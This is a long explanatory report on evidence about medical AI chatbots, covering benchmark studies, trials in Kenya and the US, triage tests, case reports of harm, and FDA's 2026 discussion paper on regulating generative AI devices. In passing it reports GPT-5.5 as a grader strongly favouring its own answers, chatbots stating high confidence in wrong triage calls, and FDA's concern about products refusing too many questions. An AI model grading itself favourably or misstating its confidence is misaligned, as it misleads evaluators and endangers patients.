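| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Clinical AI tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Doctors' own questions | 100, put to NYU's internal version of GPT | 620, put to OpenEvidence in one week |
| Other questions | 500 exam questions, 500 from HealthBench | 187 from HealthBench |
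| Graders | 12 physicians for the doctors' questions, three AI models for the rest | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method for doctors' questions | Each answer scored separately | Two answers compared side by side |

On HealthBench, the NYU team gave GPT-5.2 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, but OpenEvidence only 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%, EMARKETER reports. The general-purpose models also led on the 100 doctors' questions. There OpenEvidence tied with the AI summaries in Google's search results, according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

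Feng and colleagues measured a "win difference", the share of comparisons in which graders preferred a system's answer minus the share in which they preferred the other answer. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1, while Claude and Gemini were close to zero. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. Ties were common. Comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, graders preferred OpenEvidence 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 15%, and rated the two about equal in the remaining 40%. A win difference does not measure how many answers were wrong, since graders can prefer the better of two bad answers.

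### Why the two groups disagreed

Each group took its doctors' questions from users of one of the products it compared, and that kind of product did best in each study. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask short questions, while the questions in the other study were far longer. Doctors may also take different problems to each tool.

The groups also got opposite results on HealthBench, so the choice of questions cannot fully explain the difference. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians compared HealthBench answers directly, and OpenEvidence had a win difference of +14.1 points for accuracy. The NYU team used AI models to grade its HealthBench answers. The grading method probably matters a good deal, although the groups also tested different versions of GPT and Claude.

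AI graders can be unreliable. When Feng and colleagues had models repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. By contrast, *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports no systematic self-preference among three leading models, but finds that they often disagree with physicians and with each other. OpenEvidence also objects that HealthBench and the exam questions are public, so general-purpose models may have learned the answers in training. That objection does not apply to the 100 NYU questions, which were private, but outsiders cannot easily check the NYU result because the team published only a sample of the questions.

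The human grading in the OpenEvidence study had problems too. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts, although the tool also led among those without one. Graders tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. When two physicians graded the same pair of answers, their ratings were within one step of each other on a five-point scale about three-quarters of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance.

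Both studies also have disputed or obvious conflicts of interest. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports OpenEvidence's allegation that the NYU researchers asked to use its software to build a competing product, and published their paper after the company refused. Oermann replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests. Feng and her co-authors are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company approached them three days after the NYU paper appeared, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the graders.

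For doctors with questions like those OpenEvidence receives, the Feng study is the more useful guide, because it is larger and its questions, answers and ratings are public. It is less convincing because the company recruited the graders. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,979 OpenEvidence references and confirmed none as invented, but did not test whether they supported the tool's claims.

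### Clinicians working with AI

A third study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), examined how often AI advice could seriously harm a patient. It used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each could do. The researchers then compared the AI systems' recommendations with these ratings.

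In the July 2026 version of the study, four clinical AI tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for 20 general-purpose and medical language models. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no action. This is a weak comparison, though, because the doctors in these cases were not planning to do nothing.

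The researchers accessed the clinical tools through software connections that the companies provided. In a smaller test, they typed cases into the ordinary products by hand and got worse results wherever they could compare the two methods. Doctors may therefore get worse answers than the published scores suggest, although the tests took place on different dates and the products may have changed in between.

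Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with 101 US doctors. Each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher when doctors had access to AI. The gap was larger between doctors who used it and those who did not, but that comparison is less reliable because doctors chose whether to use it.

The doctors with AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the chatbot and often left out appropriate steps it had suggested. A plan that included those steps would have scored higher than both the doctor's plan and the AI's. The scoring may have been somewhat unfair to the doctors, since a busy physician might not write down a routine step she would take anyway. No patient received this advice, so the experiment measured the quality of the plans and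 not their effect on health.

### Members of the public working with AI

In the best-known experiment with the public, a University of Oxford study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people to read medical scenarios, work out what might be wrong and decide where to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever other help they liked.

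When given the full scenarios, the models alone identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, again no better than the control group.

Incomplete descriptions were only part of the problem. Some users received the right diagnosis but did not use it in their final answer. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that models should ask for missing information, as a doctor would. They cite a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which models flagged the information as insufficient for a decision in 5.2% of cases with a full history and only 13.8% with four-fifths of the information removed. Several of them work at a company, Atman Labs, and their article is an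 argument for a different approach to testing, not a neutral review.

All three models in the Oxford experiment date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but most tests of them use written cases and no human users. For example, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 recent chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were, and reported high confidence every time. They also reported high confidence in nearly all their other answers, so their stated confidence did not help identify the errors.

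Tests of ChatGPT Health have the same limitation. Mount Sinai researchers wrote 60 cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or access to transport, and collected 960 recommendations. Three physicians had agreed on the correct urgency of each case. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

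In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health described early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health's advice shifted towards less urgent care when a case included someone playing down the symptoms. Messages directing people to a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a person described a specific plan for self-harm.

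The 52% figure may not apply to ordinary use. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) notes that the prompts required a choice of A, B, C or D and barred ChatGPT Health from asking questions. A real user could write freely and answer follow-up questions. But in the paper's closest replication, free-text answers did slightly worse, and the best results came from naturally worded questions with a fixed set of answers. The figure also rests on a small number of distinct medical situations, because only some of the 60 cases were emergencies.

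Mount Sinai tested the version available in early 2026, before OpenAI opened the service to all US adults, and plans to test later versions. An experiment in which real people describe symptoms to the current service would combine the two approaches and be more informative than repeating either.

### What happened to patients in Kenya

The strongest evidence about patients comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat people without a doctor present. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during a visit and flag possible mistakes.

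OpenAI and Penda first studied the tool in nearly 40,000 visits. Officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent physicians. Whether patients also recovered better still had to be studied.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

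Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly lower without AI, but the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

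Reviewers were more likely to rate the documented diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when an officer had used AI Consult. The tool cost about four US cents per patient and saved about 15 cents on antibiotics. The trial found no improvement in the treatment of high blood pressure or malnutrition, or in the correct use of antibiotics.

The researchers also had experts review 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings. The experts considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases, and the experts judged that 72% of the officers' decisions to follow it or not were unjustified. As in the American experiment, clinicians did not take full advantage of good advice.

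The summary of the trial calls the tool safe, but Agweyu and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion. They point out that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and reliably measuring modest changes in deaths or hospital stays could take more than 100,000 patients. None of the 33 deaths and hospital stays they recorded appeared to result from the AI.

The results apply poorly to the 58-year-old man with pressure in his chest. The trial excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency care, and only 1.5% of the patients were over 55. It also tested a tool that Penda had adapted to Kenyan guidelines and built into its records system, which is quite different from a chatbot that a doctor opens on her phone.

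### Research falls behind the models

By the time the Penda results appeared, OpenAI had released several newer models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) describes this as a common problem. The September analysis covers 11,628 medical publications about language models from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) reported a randomised, controlled or prospective study, including 84 randomised trials.

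The researchers also measured the time between the release of the newest model named in a publication and the publication itself. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median gap was 21 months for randomised trials and three months for preprints (papers released before peer review).

The delay seems to come more from the choice of models than from slow trials. Among trials of model families that developers were still updating, the delay was about the same as in other studies, although there were only 22 such trials. The main difference was that 62% of randomised trials used a family that its developer had discontinued. Half of the trials that named a model did not specify the version, so nobody can repeat them exactly.

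The 18-month figure may be too high. The analysis relies on titles and abstracts, and it groups publications that mention only "ChatGPT" with those that name GPT-3.5, a 2022 model. A 2026 study of the current ChatGPT could therefore count as a study of an old model if its abstract gave no version. The finding that trials are scarce does not depend on this measurement. Trials are especially scarce in research on safety safeguards, where fewer than one publication in 100 reported a trial or other prospective study.

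### Documented harms

Case reports give the most detailed medical accounts of harm to individuals. In 2025, doctors reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* that a 60-year-old man had developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning after replacing the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. He had made the change after consulting ChatGPT. The doctors never saw his conversation, so could not confirm what the chatbot had told him. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it suggested bromide without a specific health warning.

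Another report, published in *Wiener klinische Wochenschrift* in 2024, concerned a man who developed double vision after a heart procedure. He asked ChatGPT about it, felt reassured and waited a day before going to hospital. Doctors there diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. He might have waited anyway, as many people with such symptoms do.

Lawsuits such as the one over Scott Winters's embolism can include complete chat records, which the doctors in the bromide case did not have, but the claims made in these lawsuits are only allegations.

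Studies of advice given during care can measure how often that advice is harmful, which case reports and lawsuits cannot. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a safety study in 16 Kenyan clinics, where an AI tool made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits, most often about medicines. Clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no patients injured by the advice, perhaps because many errors in primary care do no lasting damage.

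The small number of confirmed injuries is not very reassuring, because many people use chatbots for health advice and injuries may not be traced to it. For example, a family may not know that someone asked a chatbot before deciding to stay at home. This gap in the evidence also makes it impossible to say that injuries are common.

ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates medical accidents and tests equipment, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among its health technology hazards for 2026. It said chatbots had suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. In one of ECRI's tests, a chatbot approved placing an electrode for electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade, which could cause burns.

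ECRI's experts made the ranking by judging how severe, widespread and preventable each hazard is. It does not mean that chatbots injured more people than any other technology on the list. A hospital could reasonably use the ranking to decide what to investigate first, but not to estimate how many of its patients are at risk.

### The cost of waiting

Patients can also be harmed when they or their doctors lack good advice. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. One story cannot show how often this happens, but it is the same kind of evidence as a case report of harm.

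OpenAI argues that the main problem is now a "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them. The company benefits from wider adoption, but its argument is somewhat persuasive where care is scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. Agweyu and colleagues also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached a health service. Better decisions in those services could therefore save many lives.

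The Penda trial allows a rough estimate of the possible harm from delaying adoption. If a similar clinic network with 100,000 patients a year waited one year to adopt the same tool, the trial's central estimate implies about 500 extra treatment failures, with a plausible range from 1,300 extra to 100 fewer. This estimate does not cover patients using a general-purpose chatbot at home, for whom the Oxford experiment found no benefit. UCSF CODEX advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage.

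A fair comparison needs to count both the people a chatbot persuades to seek care and the people it wrongly reassures. Suppose 50 people with chest pain have an emergency, and ten of them would stay at home without a chatbot. The chatbot persuades eight of those ten to go to hospital, but wrongly reassures three of the other 40, who stay at home. The number who stay at home falls from ten to five, so for these 50 people the chatbot does more good than harm, despite giving three of them dangerous advice. Counting only the three would make the chatbot look harmful, while counting only the eight would exaggerate its benefit. Researchers would also need to count the people without an emergency whom it sent to hospital.

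To make this comparison with real patients, researchers need to know what similar people do without the chatbot, what its users do after reading the answer, and what happens to both groups. Oermann suggests large studies that follow the patients of doctors with and without access to language models. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, proposes comparing readmissions, medical errors, malpractice claims and deaths across health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Ethan Goh, who worked on the severe-error study, warns that these health systems also differ in many other ways.

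A health system that plans to introduce a tool anyway could avoid much of that problem by choosing at random which clinics start first. The clinics still waiting would serve as a comparison group, and nobody would wait longer than the rollout required. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials that let researchers replace the model partway through, so that the results don't apply only to an outdated version.

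Patients at home are harder to track, but some ChatGPT users have connected their medical records. With those users' permission, OpenAI could give outside researchers data on how many sought care after ChatGPT advised them to, and how many needed emergency treatment after it had not advised them to seek care. The researchers would still need a comparison group, because people who connect their records may be more careful about their health than those who do not.

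## Proposals to test models before medical use

Most studies of medical AI began after doctors and patients were already using the models. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on August 18, 2026, is a discussion paper about testing products built on generative AI before they go on sale and checking them afterwards. It includes 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it changes no policy. FDA says the paper does not set out what evidence makers will need in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out these ideas.

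Formal rules could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the key guidance came years later.

### Rating the risk of each function

FDA would rate each function of a product on two scales. One is how independently the function acts: it may give information, direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision or act alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could do, from limited to severe. The fullest public account of the agency's examples is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review. Three of them show how the scales combine:

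| Function | Independence | Harm if wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises a person | Limited | Low |
| Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to emergency care | Advises a person | Severe | High |
| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Severe | Highest |

Advice about chest pain rates as high risk even though the software only provides text. A function that acts on its own can rate lower than the stroke example if its mistakes do less harm, as with prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection.

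Software can direct someone without using words like "should". According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA thinks an answer may become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal. This can happen over the course of a conversation. For example, a man might first ask what causes chest pressure, then mention his age and a heavy lunch, and end up with advice to take an antacid and lie down. FDA would therefore consider how whole conversations are likely to develop, as well as single answers.

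The agency would also count both missed emergencies and false alarms. A chatbot that sent everyone with chest pain to hospital would never miss a heart attack, but it would cause needless anxiety and expense, and people might stop believing it.

The ratings do not yet lead to any particular requirement. Covington notes that FDA does not explain how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels correspond to the three existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants objective criteria with worked examples. It also warns that abrupt boundaries would lead companies to design products to fall just inside the category with lighter requirements.

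### Exams and practice for software

FDA is considering a two-part "competency-based" assessment, modeled on medical training, for software that accepts any question. Neither such software nor a doctor can be tested on every possible case. Doctors instead pass exams, work under supervision and face further assessment later.

In the first part, called benchmarking, the maker would run the product through large sets of test questions without involving patients. FDA lists ten elements in four groups and would choose among them according to the product's purpose and risk:

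| Group | What the tests could cover | Example for chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, keeping to the product's purpose, admitting uncertainty | Does it send the man to emergency care even if he plays down his symptoms? |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations, communication | Does it ask whether the pain spreads to his arm? |
| Reliability | Consistency across repeated questions, different wordings and groups of patients | Does the advice change if he makes spelling mistakes? |
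| Agent behaviour | Planning, noticing failed tools, stopping for human approval | Does it notice that a message to his doctor was never sent? |

A product would also fail if it refused too many questions, so a maker could not pass the safety tests by making its product decline to discuss health. The FDA would test the finished product, not just the model inside it, because hidden instructions, web search and other components affect the answers.

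Benchmarks cannot fully predict how a product will perform in practice, so the second part is clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five methods, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure:

- running the product on information from past patients;
- running it alongside live care, with its output hidden from the people giving that care;
- having trained actors play patients;
- asking clinicians to judge its output on real cases;
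- following patients in a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

The FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case. Omitting one would leave a serious gap for products aimed at patients, because only a prospective study reliably shows what people do after reading an answer. In the Oxford experiment with the public, for example, people using the models did far worse than the models alone. A similar product could do well on past cases and still fail patients. Tests with actors playing patients would catch some of these failures, but an actor working from a script may describe symptoms more completely than a frightened patient would.

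The results also depend on who grades them. FDA would want all graders, including AI graders, to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. This precaution is sensible because GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers in the OpenEvidence comparison. FDA is also considering whether outside organisations could run the benchmarks and look after the test data. RAPS reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, objected to a similar idea in an earlier consultation, arguing that outside laboratories might duplicate FDA's work and lack the context to evaluate products properly.

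The right pass mark is not obvious. Digital Health Insights points out that human clinicians face no strict limit on how many mistakes they may make. The FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". About half of all clinicians would do better than a product that matched the median, though such a product could still help someone who has no clinician to ask.

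In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) sees much of this as familiar testing under new names. She thinks FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a maker should write requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Without clear requirements, a maker has little basis for choosing a pass mark.

### Less certainty before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

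Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a model on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Innolitics builds monitoring systems for device makers, so it would probably gain business from the change. But it is right that small studies can miss problems. Suppose a product gives dangerous advice to one user in 500, and the maker tests it on 300 people. The chance that none of them receives that advice is 0.998^300, or about 55%. Among the first 100,000 customers, about 200 would receive it.

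In the same example, however, the product would reach those 200 people before anyone knew about the problem, and monitoring would reveal it only if somebody recognised the bad advice or found out what happened afterwards. Relying on monitoring is easier to defend for a product that suggests a cream for a rash than for one that advises on chest pain.

Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after a device goes on sale to settle some remaining questions about its effectiveness. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to authorise devices on that basis. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority, while those about testing before sale appear to fit existing processes.

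### When the underlying model changes

Many medical products run on another company's model and can change when that company updates it, even if the product's maker does nothing. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible controls. Depending on the change, the maker might only have to record it in its own quality system, or it might need FDA's permission first.

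Under a predetermined change control plan, a device maker describes future changes when it first applies and can then make them without a new application. Hall Render points out that this is difficult with generative AI, because a maker cannot easily describe an update that another company has not yet designed. The maker could rerun the original benchmark tests after an update and compare the scores, but it first has to learn that the model has changed. FDA asks how it could do so, for example through contracts that require notice. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers repeat a performance test every night.

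FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file" for general-purpose models. A model developer would give the agency confidential information about its training data, known weaknesses, safeguards, results on health tests and commitments to announce updates. Companies building devices on the model could then get permission to refer to the file without seeing it. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

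It is unclear why a developer would take part, and FDA acknowledges a "limited incentive to disclose". A file could attract customers who build medical products. But a developer that disclaims medical use might worry that listing health care among its model's supported uses would undermine the disclaimer.

### Has FDA already cleared a language model?

Reports conflict on whether any regulated device uses generative AI. After the discussion paper appeared, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses it "in a regulated way". That statement is probably too broad. Innolitics reports that FDA cleared a product from UpDoc on December 23, 2025, through the 510(k) route for devices comparable to one already on sale. Innolitics gives the clearance number, K253281, and cites FDA's summary of the decision.

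The two accounts may also differ on what counts as using generative AI. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, with a clinician supervising. The language model apparently talks to the patient, while preset rules govern the treatment. FDA could therefore have cleared a device that contains a language model without clearing the model to make medical decisions. A cleared product might also not be on sale yet.

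Limbic, which makes an AI therapy product, took a different route through TEMPO, an FDA pilot. In the pilot, the agency may choose not to enforce premarket requirements for certain digital devices while their makers collect data on patients. The pilot resembles the exchange that FDA is considering in its paper. Limbic's product was available by late August 2026 to people with depression insured by Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older Americans, according to Innolitics.

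Both companies presented their products for a particular medical purpose, which gave FDA something to assess.

### A chatbot whose maker claims no medical use

None of the proposed tests would apply to a general-purpose chatbot that is not legally a medical device. The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". According to Covington, the agency acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI functions now appearing in health care may fall outside its oversight but does not explain which ones.

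Suppose a company sells a chatbot for general use, rules out diagnosis and treatment in its terms, and never advertises it for health. The 58-year-old man asks it about the pressure in his chest. The answer would rate as high risk on FDA's scales, but those scales apply only to products that count as devices. The company regards its chatbot as an ordinary consumer product, so it submits no application to FDA, runs no benchmark tests for the agency and has no monitoring plan for it to check. A start-up that openly sold a chest-pain adviser built on the same model could have to meet all three requirements before its product gave the man the same answer.

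FDA could decide from the chatbot's design that its advice on symptoms is a device function after all. Hall Render advises companies to consider realistic outputs and conversations, as well as their own claims, when assessing whether their product is a device. If FDA did decide this, some of the tests would be straightforward, such as whether the chatbot recognises heart attacks and whether it sends too many healthy people to hospital.

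Other parts of the proposal would poorly suit a chatbot made to answer anything. FDA wants to test whether a product keeps to its purpose, but such a chatbot has no clear limits. The company would have to define some, perhaps by listing the symptoms it had tested the chatbot on and referring people with other symptoms elsewhere. It would also have to repeat tests whenever it changed the model, the web search or the chatbot's access to medical records. The master file would add little, since the same company makes the model and the product.

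Stricter tests for medical devices could give companies more reason to deny that their products have a medical purpose, because claiming one would cost more. Requiring less evidence before sale would lower that cost and might persuade some companies to apply for FDA authorisation. It would probably not persuade the largest developers, whose chatbots already answer health questions from hundreds of millions of people without it.

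The proposal could still help indirectly. FDA is considering shared benchmarks. If they were public, hospitals and researchers could run them on any chatbot, including one whose maker had never contacted the agency. However, the test questions might then end up in developers' training data, which would make the scores less informative. An independent organisation could avoid much of that problem by keeping the questions secret and testing popular chatbots itself, whether or not they were medical devices.

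### Comments from doctors, hospitals and industry

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and device companies sent FDA hundreds of comments. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Provider groups wanted technology companies to be accountable for the safety of their devices, while the telehealth group ATA Action wanted FDA to compare AI with the care patients would otherwise get.

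The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it thinks the word suggests a general, human-like ability. It wants FDA to test defined tasks instead, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because FDA's benchmarks cover those tasks and the agency would choose benchmarks to suit each product. But the wording could matter if a company advertised its product as clinically competent after it passed a test on chest pain, because patients could reasonably assume it was competent to assess their headaches too.

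The Chamber also asks FDA to decide whether each function is a device before rating its risk. It says that using generative AI, or using software in a clinic, should not by itself make a function a device. This approach would give companies more certainty, but it would keep the present gap for general-purpose chatbots, since a dangerous function would not be rated if it did not meet the definition of a device.

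Monitoring is also in dispute. FDA asks how to divide the work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. In an earlier consultation on AI devices, the American Hospital Association argued in December 2025 that the monitoring of devices after sale still had gaps, and asked for a risk-based approach, 24x7 Magazine reports. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, told FDA that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive. Device makers would bear much of the cost of new rules, so AdvaMed has an interest in avoiding them. Its argument is also weaker for generative AI. Lenz points out that the existing rules call for new verification when a maker changes a design, but a generative product's performance can drift without any distinct change.

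### Should AI have a licence to practise?

Some academics would take the comparison with doctors further. In 2024, Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal argued that regulators should treat generative AI in medicine less like a device and more like a clinician, with required training, exams, supervised work and later reassessment. Innolitics reports that FDA's paper cites an article by Patel and Blumenthal and a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. FDA adapts the idea to device law and does not propose to issue licences.

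A licence and a device authorisation differ in ways that matter for general-purpose chatbots:

| | Doctor's licence | Device authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | A state board | FDA |
| What it covers | The practice of medicine in general | A product's stated uses |
| What makes it necessary | What the person does | Mainly what the maker intends |

A person who diagnoses and treats patients needs a licence even if she tells them she is not a doctor. If states applied the same principle to software, a disclaimer would protect a chatbot's developer much less than it does under device law. But a licence is a poor fit for a model. A doctor stays much the same after passing an exam, but a developer can replace a model overnight. A state board can also suspend a doctor or question her about a mistake, while a penalty for a chatbot would have to fall on its developer.

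Licensing also raises a legal doubt about FDA's own plan. Law360 reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and see a risk of confusion between regulators. States judge whether doctors are competent, and FDA would be making a similar judgement about software. The objection is not very strong against the tests themselves, since FDA already has to determine whether a device works for its stated use. It is stronger for software that would treat patients alone, because state law would still determine whether a product that FDA found safe and effective may practise medicine.

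*Who can be licensed as a physician?*, from the American Medical Association (AMA), describes the association's new policy against licensing AI as a physician. The AMA distinguishes AI that supports care from the practice of medicine, which it reserves for physicians. It has an interest in protecting its members' work, but it does not reject every increase in AI's role. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, the association's framework for AI agents would require an agent to earn clinical authority through evidence.

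States have begun to apply their own rules. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could still argue that it offers conversation and not therapy, so the law could lead to disputes over what counts as therapy. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software worked alone. Utah could set that condition because Doctronic wanted permission to prescribe. A developer that says its chatbot does not practise medicine has no reason to ask for permission, so a state would have to bring a case against the developer before it could set conditions.

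## Detecting unreviewed use and its errors

When nobody tests a chatbot on medical tasks before doctors and patients rely on it, someone has to find its mistakes while people are using it. Hospitals and regulators collect reports of medical errors, but those reports depend on someone noticing the error and knowing which product was involved. When a chatbot wrote the text, often nobody notices the error or knows which chatbot it came from.

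### Why existing reports miss these errors

The FDA keeps reports of medical device problems in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals have to report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving devices legally on sale. A general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't count as a device, so nobody has to report it when a chatbot gives the wrong advice to someone with chest pain.

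The database is of limited use even for AI products that are devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 with 823 AI devices that FDA had cleared. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. The study also attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but its own breakdown by product type shows that the share can be at most about 82%.

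None of the reports gave the location of the event, which matters because a model's accuracy can vary between hospitals, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had made the report. The database also has only three types of event: malfunction, injury and death. A gradual loss of accuracy as a hospital's patients change fits none of these well until it harms someone.

Hospitals' own incident forms often have no field for AI, as in the veterans' health system. MedStar, another American health system, gave its staff a way to flag AI in incident reports. Its safety lead, Ratwani, called this "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, because staff may see a problem without connecting it to AI. Once a doctor signs an AI-drafted note, it looks like any other note in the record. If the next doctor finds a wrong dose in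 it, she will probably report a dosing error without suspecting the software.

According to *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, more than 95% of the adverse events documented in medical records never reach official reports. An AI field on the reporting form would therefore help only with the small share of events that staff report.

In August 2026 ECRI, the patient-safety non-profit, opened a confidential route for reporting errors and near misses involving AI, including AI tools as well as devices. It also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey can't provide an error rate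 because it did not count the AI outputs produced at respondents' organisations. The 35% who were unsure are probably the most useful result, since tracking errors is part of many respondents' jobs.

### What each method can and cannot find

Hospitals and developers have several other ways to look for unreviewed use and its errors, and each leaves a different gap.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Who holds the data |
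|---|---|---|---|
| Network and account logs | Connections to AI services and, for an approved chatbot, the questions themselves | Personal phones; whether the answers were right | The hospital |
| Inventory of tools | Products the hospital knows it has | Personal accounts and new AI features in old software | The hospital |
| Labels on AI-drafted records | Which notes to check | Text pasted in from an outside chatbot | The hospital and sometimes the supplier |
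| Sampled review | How often errors occur | Most individual errors, and very rare ones | The hospital |
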